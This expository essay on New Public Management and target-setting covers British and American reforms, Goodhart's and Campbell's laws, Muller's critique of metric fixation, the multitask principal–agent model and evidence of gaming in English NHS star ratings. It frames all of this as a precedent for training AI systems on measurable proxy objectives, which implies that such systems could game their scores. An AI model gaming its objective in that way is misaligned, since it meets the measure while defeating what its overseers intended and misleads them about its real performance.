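# New Public Management and Metric Fixation as a Precedent for AI Objectives

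## How targets and performance pay entered government, and the case for them

New Public Management is the usual name for the reforms that, from the 1980s, brought business methods, explicit targets and measured results into government. Britain, Australia and New Zealand adopted them early, and much of the rich world followed. The best-known device is the target, a required level of a published measure with rewards or penalties attached. For example, a hospital must see its patients within a set number of hours, or a school must get a set number of pupils through an exam, and someone's budget or job depends on the result.

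Developers of AI systems do something that looks similar. They usually cannot fully write down what they want from a system, so they pick something a computer can score and train the system to raise the score. Writers on AI have taken the history of public targets, and the complaints of critics such as the historian Jerry Muller, as a warning about this practice. The reformers who introduced targets were trying to fix a real problem, and any account of what government by targets shows about giving an AI system a measurable objective has to start with that problem.

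### Britain, 1979 to 1991

Margaret Thatcher became prime minister in 1979 believing that the civil service was bloated and out of date. *One step forward, two steps back* recounts that over her first weekend in office she put Derek Rayner, a Marks & Spencer executive known for cutting costs, in charge of a small Efficiency Unit. Rayner's teams of young officials spent three months studying one part of Whitehall at a time and then proposed savings. Departments were slow to act on the proposals. The National Audit Office found that by March 1986 the proposals had saved £51 million of the £215 million the teams had identified.

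The Financial Management Initiative, launched in May 1982, aimed to reform the system as a whole. Ann Widdecombe, a junior minister, later said in a written answer in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, that it aimed for managers at all levels to have a clear view of their objectives, measure performance against them and make the best use of their resources. The scheme needed good management information, and Thatcher (1983) told her ministers in a minute, *Improving Financial Management*, to make sure it was accurate and timely. By 1987 more than 1,500 managers had budgets of their own, according to a minister in Hansard (1987), who added that it was "increasingly unrealistic" to separate the initiative's effects from those of other reforms.

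Kate Jenkins, Karen Caines and Andrew Jackson of the Efficiency Unit reviewed these efforts in the winter of 1986–87 and concluded that they were not working. The government held back their report until after the 1987 election. Thatcher announced the plan in February 1988 in a Commons statement, *Civil Service Management*, and told MPs that many civil service managers wanted further change.

The plan, known as Next Steps, was to split each department into a small core that would advise ministers and separate executive agencies that would run services such as prisons, benefits and job centres. Each agency's chief executive would get some freedom over hiring, pay and structure, and in return would accept performance targets and answer to Parliament for the agency's money. John Major, who succeeded Thatcher, counted 50 agencies in May 1991, according to Hansard (1991). The number peaked at about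 140 in 1998, and at the programme's height 78 per cent of civil servants worked in an agency. Ministers were supposed to agree each agency's targets, but Talbot and Talbot say that often they did not. On whether agencies improved management, they conclude "probably yes and no", citing better efficiency and customer service in many cases but also a good deal of bureaucracy.

Whitehall had also experimented with merit bonuses for senior officials since the mid-1980s, and in July 1991 the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, made linking pay to performance a general principle. He wrote in an answer in Hansard (1991) that public pay should make "a regular and direct link" between a person's contribution to the standard of service and their reward.

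Two days earlier Major had launched the Citizen's Charter, a programme covering all public services. He told the Commons that every public body would now have to tell the public what standard of service it was aiming for and how close it had come (Hansard, 1991). The version of the statement given to the Lords, also in Hansard (1991), lists more measures, including local and national performance targets, pay "more related to performance" and tougher inspection. Explaining the Charter in his autobiography, which Castellani quotes, Major wrote that government had focused too much on the money going in and too little on the service coming out, and that failure should ideally bring financial sanctions. The Charter combined objectives, published results and money, which had entered British government at different times and by different routes.

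### The doctrines, and the American version

That same year Hood (1991), a professor of public administration in London, set out the movement's doctrines under the name that stuck. There were seven. Three of them make up the theory of targets:

- Named managers at the top should be "free to manage", because nobody can hold a committee or a rulebook to account.
- Goals and standards should be explicit, preferably in numbers.
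- Control should work through outputs, so that resources and rewards follow measured results, and procedure matters less.

The remaining doctrines called for breaking large organisations into units, more competition, private-sector styles of management, and thrift.

Hood doubted that these ideas were consistent with each other, because they came from two sources. One was a line of business thinking, going back to scientific management, which held that a professional manager can run anything if left alone to do it. The other was a branch of economics that includes principal–agent theory. In that theory, a principal delegates a job to an agent, who has their own aims and usually knows more about the work than the principal can observe. A minister is the principal of an agency's chief executive, who is in turn the principal of the staff. If the principal cannot observe the agent's effort, the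 obvious remedy is to pay for results. Economists dominated in New Zealand, where the reforms were unusually coherent, while managers dominated in Britain and Australia, where the reforms were less so.

Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand pushed the movement hard, so it was not simply a project of the political right. Its advocates presented it as a neutral set of methods that could be adjusted to serve any elected government's goals.

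The United States tried performance pay before Britain did. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, federal managers kept half of their automatic annual raise and competed for the rest through performance ratings. Money was short, and managers with satisfactory ratings often earned less than non-managers who had stayed on the old scale. Congress replaced the scheme in 1984, and the replacement lapsed in the early 1990s with little evidence that it had improved performance.

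Enthusiasm for measurement continued despite this record. *Reinventing Government* (1992), by the writer David Osborne and the former city manager Ted Gaebler, became a bestseller. The American Prospect (1994), a liberal magazine, credited its "upbeat principles" with putting administrative reform on the political agenda and into airport bookshops. It also argued that liberals need government to work, because conservatives benefit whenever an ambitious programme fails.

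Bill Clinton's administration took up these ideas in 1993 with the National Performance Review, led by Vice President Al Gore, which proposed a chief operating officer for every agency and a council of these officers to promote "managing for results". In the same year Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act, which requires federal agencies to write strategic plans, set measurable annual goals and report on them. *Using Performance Measures in the Federal Budget Process* (1993) concluded that measures help management and financial reporting but have only limited influence on where money goes. *Managing for Results*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described key parts of the legal framework as still in their first years in 1998.

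These regimes were fairly gentle, and an agency that missed a goal mostly had to explain itself. The harsher version came later, under Tony Blair, and built on the managers, budgets and data systems left by the earlier reforms. *Central Government and Frontline Performance* dates it from 1998, when British departments took on central targets. Many departments did not take the targets seriously enough, and in 2001 the government created a Prime Minister's Delivery Unit to press for the ones the prime minister cared about most. By 2004 there were 110 targets across government. English hospitals also received published star ratings.

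### What the reformers were objecting to

Osborne and Gaebler's central argument is that an organisation that does not measure results cannot tell success from failure. It therefore cannot reward success, will probably reward failure by accident, and cannot learn from either. Traditional public services closely controlled their inputs (budget lines, staff numbers, procedures) but knew very little about their results. An office could follow every rule and spend its budget on time while helping hardly anyone, and none of its figures would show this.

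Osborne and Peter Plastrik made the same point about staff in a later manual, *The Reinventor's Fieldbook* (2000). Paying marginal and superior employees alike "promotes mediocrity and waste", they wrote, because the best people see that nobody values the difference, turn cynical, and either slacken or leave. They worried at least as much about good work going unrecognized as about idleness, which is a kinder view of public servants than critics of the movement sometimes allow.

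The older system had relied on trust where the work was too expert for rules, so doctors judged doctors and teachers judged teachers. Reformers complained that this let bad services carry on for years. In England, the case that did most to support their argument was children's heart surgery in Bristol. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995 some 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery there than would have died in a typical unit. Colleagues had raised concerns and there was plenty of data, but no outside body accepted responsibility for comparing the unit's results with those of others and acting on the difference.

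Finally, reformers proposed to free managers from detailed rules and judge them by results instead. Such rules stop a manager from doing harm, but they also stop her from moving money from printed forms to telephone staff when that would plainly serve people better. Ministers needed to measure results to delegate safely, because otherwise they would simply lose control. Critics whom Hood cites thought the freedom was partly a sham, because whatever was not forbidden tended to be compulsory.

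The reformers had a strong account of what was wrong with government, but in 1991 Hood found "remarkably little independent evidence" on whether their changes saved money. The best study he could point to, by Andrew Dunsire and colleagues, tentatively linked a stronger focus on results with higher productivity, but it had no control groups and did not fully test for trends that were already under way.

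### The control loop, and four ways of describing its weakness

The treatment is a loop with three steps, which a telephone helpline can illustrate. In *Setting Customer Service Standards*, a document from Gore's review, the US Social Security Administration promised that callers would get through on their first try. Suppose a benefits office wants to use a target to manage its helpline.

1. **State the result in measurable form.** "Help the people who ring us" becomes "answer nine calls in ten within a minute".
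2. **Monitor it.** The telephone system logs every wait, and head office publishes the monthly figures.
3. **Attach consequences.** Managers who hit the target get a bonus, and managers who miss it have to explain why and may lose their posts.

The process then repeats. Reformers disagreed about how much weight to put on the third step. Osborne and Gaebler thought that measuring results would change an organisation even if no money depended on the results. Metzenbaum, in *Performance Accountability*, a later American guide for public managers, wanted a system that was "measurement rich, and inquisitive but not punitive".

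The time a caller waits is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Callers want their problem solved, and a short wait is usually a fairly good sign that an office solves problems well. But staff can also shorten the wait by picking up at once and putting the caller on hold, or by rushing callers with complicated cases off the line. This is called gaming, which means meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose, including by neglecting what is not measured or reporting falsely.

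In an appendix on the art of performance measurement, Osborne and Gaebler warned against confusing activity with results, against perverse incentives, and against "creaming", in which a job-training scheme judged by its placement rate takes on people who would have found work anyway. They advised managers to design measures with the staff who do the work, use qualitative judgement alongside the numbers, revise the measures every year, and have an impartial office do the measuring. This advice is sensible, and later enthusiasts did not always follow it. But it assumes that a bad measure is only badly designed, and that enough revision will fix it.

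Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had already given a reason to doubt that. Economists had found a fairly steady statistical relation between the amount of money in the British economy, national income and interest rates, and the Bank hoped to use it to steer the growth of money. After the Bank loosened its controls on lending in 1971, the relation broke down. It had described how banks and borrowers behaved under the old conditions, and they responded to the new ones without any cheating. In a 1975 paper Goodhart stated what is now called Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. (The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.) Thatcher's government then adopted targets for the money supply in 1980, overshot them, and gave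 them up within the decade.

In what is now called Campbell's law, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it is meant to track. *Holding Accountability to Account* contrasts this with the experiments at the Hawthorne electrical works in the 1920s, where workers sped up merely because researchers were studying them, though they had no stake in the findings. The rewards and punishments in an accountability system give people a motive to look more competent than they are, by fraud if necessary.

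Hood warned that New Public Management "assumes a culture of public service honesty as given" while removing some of the devices earlier governments had used to protect that honesty, such as fixed salaries, permanent posts and rules of procedure. He also suggested that an organisation worried about catastrophe should control its inputs and processes, because control by measured output builds up pressure to misinform. He left open whether the reforms would erode honesty. Countries such as Britain and Australia were, in his view, still relying on an inherited public service ethic, so any damage would probably show first in places where that ethic was weaker.

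## Muller's case against metric fixation, and how targets distort work

Hood worried that the reforms might wear away the honesty of public servants. Muller (2018), in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, makes a broader complaint, which is that targets push aside the judgment of people who know the work. He calls the outlook behind them metric fixation, and it consists of three beliefs:

- Standardised numbers that compare performance can and should replace judgment based on experience and talent.
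- Publishing the numbers ensures that institutions do what they are there to do.
- The best way to motivate the people inside them is to attach rewards and penalties to the numbers, in money or in reputation.

The literary scholar Stefan Collini quotes Muller's definition in full in his review of the book for the London Review of Books. Muller ends the definition by describing metric fixation as the persistence of these beliefs despite the harm they do in practice. Metric fixation is therefore harmful by definition, and a target that works well is not a case of it. The definition doesn't establish how many of the targets in schools, hospitals and police forces are cases of metric fixation.

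### The harms, and when Muller thinks metrics help

Muller puts gaming first among the ways targets distort work. He writes that if police officers win promotion by lowering the rate of major crimes in their district, some will record a serious offence as a minor one or fail to record it. When New York State published surgeons' death rates for coronary bypass operations, the rates fell, but surgeons could improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients, who were then left out of the data. *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an essay Muller wrote for The American Interest before the book, quotes an academic review that confirmed surgeons do avoid high-risk patients. The review also judged the net effect of publication unclear, a milder conclusion than the example suggests.

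The next harm is goal displacement, where people pursue the measure and neglect the purpose behind it. American teachers whose jobs depended on maths and English scores spent less time on history, art and music. In Britain, according to Muller, a scheme that paid doctors for treating certain conditions led to worse care for other conditions.

Other harms build up slowly. Staff spend hours compiling figures that nobody reads. Managers add rules to stop the gaming, and the rules slow everyone down. Colleagues cooperate less and avoid projects that may fail. Muller gives the example of the intelligence analysts who found Osama bin Laden, whose measured productivity was zero every month for years until they succeeded. But a team that was never going to find bin Laden would have had the same record, and a supervisor would still have needed some way to tell the two apart. Muller also asks whether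 metrics have contributed to economic stagnation, but leaves the question open.

Muller compares metric fixation with Soviet planning. Planners set each factory an output target, and managers met it with shoddy goods. He argues that schools and police forces now meet their targets in a similar way, by graduating students with minimal skills and downgrading thefts to petty offences. He also points out that the politicians responsible for these targets often say they are devoted to capitalism.

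Muller does not oppose measurement, but he distinguishes using it for diagnosis from using it to reward and punish people. A police department can use crime reports to decide where to send its cars, and surgeons can compare results to learn from one another, without giving anyone much reason to distort the data. His favourite success is an American project to reduce infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. A checklist of five procedures cut infections drastically, and publishing the results helped other hospitals improve. Muller thinks the project worked because it appealed to doctors' professional pride without threatening anyone.

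Muller accepts that tying pay to measured performance can work where a job is simple, repetitive and fully measurable and people do it mainly for the money. For other jobs, he wants the people who do the work to help design the measures, as Osborne and Gaebler had advised. He also wants someone to check that the information is worth the cost of collecting it.

### Older than New Public Management

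Muller traces metric fixation back beyond the 1980s to Victorian England, where a school's government grant came to depend on its pupils' examination results. Rapple's *Payment by Results* describes this system, which examined every elementary pupil annually and lasted from 1862 until 1897.

Muller's 2015 essay starts with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who coined the term "scientific management". Taylor wanted managers to replace workmen's know-how with methods that the managers had planned and could monitor. Robert McNamara, who had taught at Harvard Business School and run Ford, brought measurement to the Vietnam War as defence secretary. He treated counts of enemy dead as a measure of progress, although few generals believed in them and many knew that officers exaggerated or invented them.

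From the 1950s, American business schools trained general managers who could move between industries. These managers relied on standard figures because they did not know any one business well. Principal–agent theory then gave academic form to a general distrust of employees. The management writer Tom Peters popularised the motto "What gets measured gets done" in 1986, according to Muller's *The Metric God That Failed*, and spreadsheets made the measuring easier.

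In Muller's history, New Public Management is one of several ways metric fixation spread, though an important one. He thinks Britain led in many respects, especially in its universities, health service and police. Some early critics were conservatives, including the historian Elie Kedourie, who attacked the Thatcher government's 1987 plan to fund universities by performance indicators. He argued that efficiency only means something relative to a purpose, and that a university is not a business.

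### A model with two tasks

Muller collects harms from many fields but has no precise account of when to expect them. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supply one. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought teachers would stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and instead drill whatever was in the exam. Earlier versions of principal–agent theory could not represent the opponents' worry, because the agent in them had a single task and chose only how much of it to do.

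In the 1991 model, the agent divides effort among several tasks. The simplest version assumes that only total effort is tiring, so the tasks compete for the agent's time. It also assumes that the agent likes working up to a limit, and will do that much without a bonus, dividing the time however the employer asks.

Suppose a worker willingly works 10 hours, 5 on a task her employer can measure and 5 on a task the employer can't. The employer then offers a bonus for the measured task. The worker now works 12 hours, all on that task, because time spent on the other task earns no bonus.

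| | Measured hours (m) | Unmeasured hours (u) | Value if both tasks are essential, √(m × u) | Value if the unmeasured task is minor, m + u/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Bonus | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If the employer needs both tasks, the bonus makes the work worthless, even though the worker puts in longer hours and the measured result more than doubles. If the unmeasured task matters only a little, the bonus more than doubles the value of the work, before subtracting the bonus's cost. The worker's behavior and the performance figures are the same in both cases, so nobody can learn from the figures how much the unmeasured task matters, and the harm depends on that.

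Holmström and Milgrom prove a general result about how rewarding measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work. In one example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worth nothing to her. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance, the best is then a fixed wage, because even a small bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline.

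The result is so stark because effort on one task fully displaces effort on the other. When it displaces only some, the best bonus depends on B₁ − d × B₂, where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of test drill is worth 1, an hour of creative teaching is worth 3, and each hour of drill displaces half an hour of creative teaching. The quantity is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the school should not reward drill at all. If drill instead made creative teaching easier, d would be negative, and the case for a bonus would be stronger than the value of drill alone suggests. A noisy measure shrinks the best bonus further, because a risk-averse worker wants compensation for bearing the risk.

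In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) argues that it may be best not to reward performance on a measure, even a perfectly accurate one. An employer who wants more of a task she can barely measure can pay for it on poor evidence, weaken the rewards for whatever competes with it, or redesign the jobs. The 1991 paper recommends giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first.

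The second task may also be cheating. At the American bank Wells Fargo, superiors measured branch managers' sales daily, and the managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. By the figures Holmström cites, the fake accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and lost its reputation. In Atlanta, where test scores had become high-stakes for teachers, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools.

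### Ratchets, thresholds and four identical reports

A government target usually has a pass mark, which creates problems that a simple bonus does not. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) set out a theory of government by targets, then test it on the English health service. They argue that government by targets treats a part as the whole. Ministers choose a priority area and give less weight to everything outside it. Even inside that area, they have good measures of some things, poor measures of others and no data on the rest. The system works as intended only if the omissions do not matter and gaming is rare.

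Bevan and Hood identify three kinds of gaming from the Soviet record. The ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A factory manager who far exceeds the target will face a harder one next year, so a sensible manager exceeds it only slightly and holds back the rest. In the threshold effect, results cluster where they just meet the target. Managers who fall short try to reach it, while those who are well above it can let their standards slip. Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of important work that it leaves out, as the worker with the bonus did.

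Reducing either the ratchet effect or the threshold effect tends to worsen the other. If planners set one target for everyone, a manager has less reason to hide what she can do, but the best performers can meet it without full effort. If planners base each target on past performance, they punish success. Holmström's lecture describes a salesperson whose bonus depends on reaching a monthly total. Near the end of the month, she may push sales into the next one, either because she has already reached the total or because she no longer can. A flat commission on every sale would remove that temptation, but it would not reward work that produces no sales.

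The amount of gaming also depends on the managers. Some report their own failures unprompted, and others make an honest effort but don't volunteer their mistakes. A third group shares the government's aims but games the target when it has a reason and an opportunity, and a few managers reject the aims and falsify data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers will start gaming targets too if they see others rewarded for it.

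Suppose the benefits office with the telephone helpline reports that it answered nine calls in ten within a minute. Head office, which does not know what sort of managers it has, cannot tell which of these things happened:

1. Callers got through quickly and got the help they needed, and the rest of the office's work went well too.
2. Callers got good help, but the office took staff away from answering letters, and claims sent by post now wait for weeks.
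3. Staff picked up within a minute and put callers on hold.
4. The office missed the target and hid the failure, perhaps by starting the clock only after a long recorded message.

To tell them apart, head office needs evidence from outside the target, such as a survey of callers or an audit of the telephone logs.

### Do rewards weaken motivation?

The worker in the two-task model never stops liking the job, and would go back to spending 5 hours on each task if the employer withdrew the bonus. Muller also claims that external rewards can displace the satisfaction people take in skill, respect and shared purpose. If he is right, the damage could outlast the bonus. Studies of performance pay are the obvious place to look for evidence of this.

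David Marsden and Ray Richardson surveyed staff at the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax authority, after it introduced merit pay. In *Performing for Pay?* (1994) they reported that staff generally approved of the principle, but few thought the scheme had made them work better, and many thought it had damaged morale. They concluded that any gain in motivation was very modest and the net effect may have been negative.

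The survey is good evidence for Muller, but it recorded what staff said about their motivation and did not measure their output. The merit pay also depended on a manager's appraisal, which is closer to the experienced judgment Muller defends than to a numerical target. Many staff considered the appraisal unfair, and attaching money to it still caused resentment.

Wider reviews are more favorable to incentives. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford pooled four decades of research in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (2014). They found that interest in the work predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. Interest still predicted performance when incentives were present, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards simply displace interest. The split between quality and quantity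 is roughly what the two-task model predicts, since quantity is usually easier to measure.

Lam Pham, Tuan Nguyen and Matthew Springer combined 37 studies in *Teacher Merit Pay* (2021). In the American studies, merit pay raised test scores by about 0.04 of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect varied with the scheme's design. These schemes often reward test scores, so the result is weak evidence of how merit pay affects the parts of teaching that no test covers.

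Rewards can also backfire without affecting how much people love the work. *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives* reports an experiment in fifty Houston public schools that paid students, parents and teachers. In the researchers' model, people do not know how able they are. An incentive leads them to try harder, and some who discover that they are less able than they had thought then put in less effort than before. The data fitted this prediction.

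On this evidence, performance pay often slightly improves whatever it rewards and sometimes also causes resentment. The claim that it generally destroys professional motivation is much less well supported.

### Objections to the book

Several reviewers thought Muller chose his cases too conveniently. Undark's *Measure for Measure* (2018) objected that he relies too much on anecdotes, such as one about two British policemen who criticised how their colleagues recorded crimes. The review preferred the ten-step checklist at the end of the book. Collini, who largely agrees with Muller, noted that the book does not engage with the extensive technical literature, and that many specialists would give a more positive account. He also thought the eye-catching absurdities distracted from how often one group uses metrics to control another.

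The complaint about selection has merit, because a series of failures shows that metrics can fail but not how often. One example is Muller's treatment of No Child Left Behind, the 2001 American law that penalised schools for poor test results. In a 2015 essay, he called its benefits elusive and said that primary pupils' scores rose no faster than before. He cited a study by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob in his notes, but only for the reformers' reasoning. Dee and Jacob compared states that already had similar systems with states that did not, using a national test that carried no consequences for schools. They found that the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 of a standard deviation by 2007, with no similar gain in reading. Teaching to the state tests cannot easily explain this substantial gain in maths.

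Muller gave a partial answer in an interview when the book came out. He said he did not mean his chapters to be definitive about any field, and that he wanted to explore cases where metrics had and had not worked, and to generalise from them. This is a fair defence of a book about how metrics go wrong, but it does not support the publisher's promise that readers will learn "why paying for measured performance doesn't work".

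The economist Pierre Lemieux reviewed Muller's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He called it moderate but thought it overlooked a basic difference between business and government. A barber who neglects his customers loses money, so he can judge how he is doing by his profit, whatever else he measures. A tax-funded service has no such signal, and people have to pay for it whether they like it or not. Lemieux concludes that government needs measurement and publicity more than business does, and that it should do less.

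In The American Interest, Muller concedes that the suspicion that public institutions serve their own staff is "sometimes well-founded". But he would rather have practitioners use the data among themselves than have outsiders use it to reward and punish them. This does not answer the reformers' hardest case, the Bristol heart unit, where the practitioners already had the data.

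## What targets did in the English health service

Tony Blair's ministers stopped relying on professionals to regulate themselves, an approach that had let failures such as Bristol's continue. From 2001 to 2005 they published annual star ratings, which gave zero to three stars to each NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or an ambulance service. Reported performance improved quickly, but critics suspected that trusts had achieved this by manipulating the figures and neglecting patients the targets didn't cover. Few target regimes have left such good evidence for testing these suspicions.

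### Star ratings, and the countries without them

A trust's rating drew on about 50 measures, but a few key targets mattered most. For general hospitals, six of the nine key targets concerned waiting times. Three-star trusts got more freedom from central control. Ministers publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their posts. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes a zero-rated hospital where nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

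Scotland and Wales took charge of their own health services in 1999 and did not adopt star ratings. They had targets for waiting times, but they did not publicly rank hospitals or threaten managers in the same way, and people in both countries thought that failing organisations got extra money. Health spending rose steeply in all three countries, so researchers can use Scotland and Wales as a rough guide to what would have happened in England without the ratings. For example, if the share of patients with long waits fell by 10 percentage points in England and by 4 in Scotland, they would attribute the extra 6 points to the English regime.

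The comparison is valid only if the countries would otherwise have followed similar trends. It also cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the public shaming and the threat of dismissal, because England introduced all three together.

### Ambulances

The main ambulance target was to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. England and Wales both set it for 2001. The table, from figures in Bevan and Hamblin, shows how many English ambulance services met this standard and two others, out of 32 services in the first year and 31 afterwards.

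| Standard | Weight in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Services improved where the ratings put the most weight and hardly anywhere else. The two-task model predicts the decline in the middle row, although the table alone cannot prove that services diverted ambulances from less urgent calls.

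Wales never reached 60% on the category A standard, even though the government lowered the target to 65% in 2004 and to 60% in 2005 after the Welsh service missed it. The Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England did. Scotland also stayed below 60% from 2004, though its deadline for the target was several years later.

Some of the English improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than 8 minutes to bring them under the limit. It then examined the records of every service in England. Normally, a service that reaches many patients in the eighth minute reaches only slightly fewer in the ninth. At some services, the number of recorded responses jumped at 8 minutes and dropped sharply just after. The inspectors used the trend between 7 and 8 minutes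 to predict the number of responses in the following minute, and at most of the suspect services the recorded number differed from the prediction by more than chance would explain. One service had a spike at every whole minute, but this was because staff rounded the times they wrote down.

About a third of the services had corrected times by hand. The inspectors estimated that these corrections added at most 6 percentage points to a service's result, while results had risen by up to 20 points since 1999, so this form of cheating cannot explain the larger gains. Some services also made real changes that would make them faster. In Essex, for example, new managers improved staffing and bought new vehicles.

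Loose definitions are harder to allow for. Each service decided for itself what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Services also disagreed about when to start timing a response. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one service. A service that kept the same odd definition for years could still have made real improvements, but one that narrowed its definition could improve its figures without responding any faster. The inspectors put an upper limit on the effect of corrected times, but nobody has done so for narrowed definitions.

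The problem continued after the inspectors exposed it. In 2006 the Department of Health reported that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. At the Wiltshire service, which the inspectors had already found was one of the worst offenders, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Officials justified the ambulance target by saying it could save as many as 1,800 heart attack patients a year. A study of cardiac arrests in Scotland gave this some support. Of the patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that 8% would survive if help came within 8 minutes and 10% if it came within 5. But the star ratings did not include survival after cardiac arrest. A crew that arrived even a second late missed the target, and whether the patient survived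 made no difference.

### Waiting lists

English hospitals had to ensure that by March 2001 nobody was waiting more than 18 months for a planned operation. The limit then fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than a year. Bevan and Hood put the share at 10% of patients on the list in Scotland and 16% in Wales.

The official figures are not a safe basis for comparing countries. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) found in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* that Scotland's published statistics left out anyone who had put off treatment or whom the hospital judged to be a low priority. Scotland did this even without threatening anyone's job over waiting times. In December 2002 the exclusions removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting, so Scotland appeared to meet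 its own 12-month guarantee.

The researchers therefore used three sets of data, including unpublished Scottish records. England did better than Scotland in all three. By the more cautious estimates, the regime cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about a fifth, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%.

The same team then checked whether the targets had harmed other care. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, estimated that the regime shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. If hospitals had achieved this by neglecting other work, one would expect fewer emergency admissions, shorter stays or more deaths. Compared with Scotland, emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change. Planned admissions rose by 11%. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission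 fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients.

The researchers did find some manipulation. A hospital could remove patients from the list, or suspend them as unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time. To see whether the target encouraged this, the researchers measured the share of patients on each hospital's list who would exceed the limit within three months unless treated. For every extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Some of those removals may have been overdue corrections to the list. But Propper and colleagues acknowledge that the death rates cover only patients whom a hospital treated, so they don't show what happened to people who left the list and never had an operation.

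The comparison with Wales also favours the English regime, but it showed a drawback that the Scottish comparison had not. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) found that the targets almost eliminated the longest waits. At first, however, hospitals did this partly by treating people near the limit ahead of people who had joined the list more recently, so the number waiting between three and nine months went up. This made the average wait up to a month longer in the first two years than it would otherwise have been, but the effect had gone by the fourth year.

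Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals had reordered their waiting lists, but they looked at whether urgent patients were admitted within two weeks and whether more patients arrived with complications. Their finding could still hold if hospitals delayed patients with routine conditions but not urgent ones.

The eye clinic at one major hospital met its target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. This was a plain case of output distortion, and the worst on record. None of the studies above would have detected it, because going blind at home doesn't affect national statistics on deaths or lengths of stay.

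Nobody knows how common such cases were, because the figures behind the ratings were not systematically audited. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The ratings also missed the kind of failure that gave the reformers their strongest case. Bevan and Hood point out that the deaths at Bristol would not have damaged the hospital's star rating, because the key targets did not cover them.

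### Emergency departments

The best-known English target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department before going home, to a ward or to another hospital. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming in.

In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an official survey said they had. Patients may have misjudged long, unpleasant waits, but such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients did report an improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures suggested.

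Bevan and Hood collected several ways in which hospitals gamed the emergency targets:

- Some brought in extra staff, or cancelled operations, for the period in which the government was measuring performance.
- Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls.
- A related target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted, so some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

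They also cite a study that found departures peaked at the four-hour mark, though much less sharply than ambulance times had at eight minutes.

Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for such effects across 155 hospital trusts. They found that waits had fallen dramatically, and they found no evidence of the distortions critics had predicted. This is good evidence that gaming did not do widespread, visible damage. It does not rule out the documented cases, because a comparison of whole trusts can easily miss a practice that is rare or that every trust adopts to the same degree.

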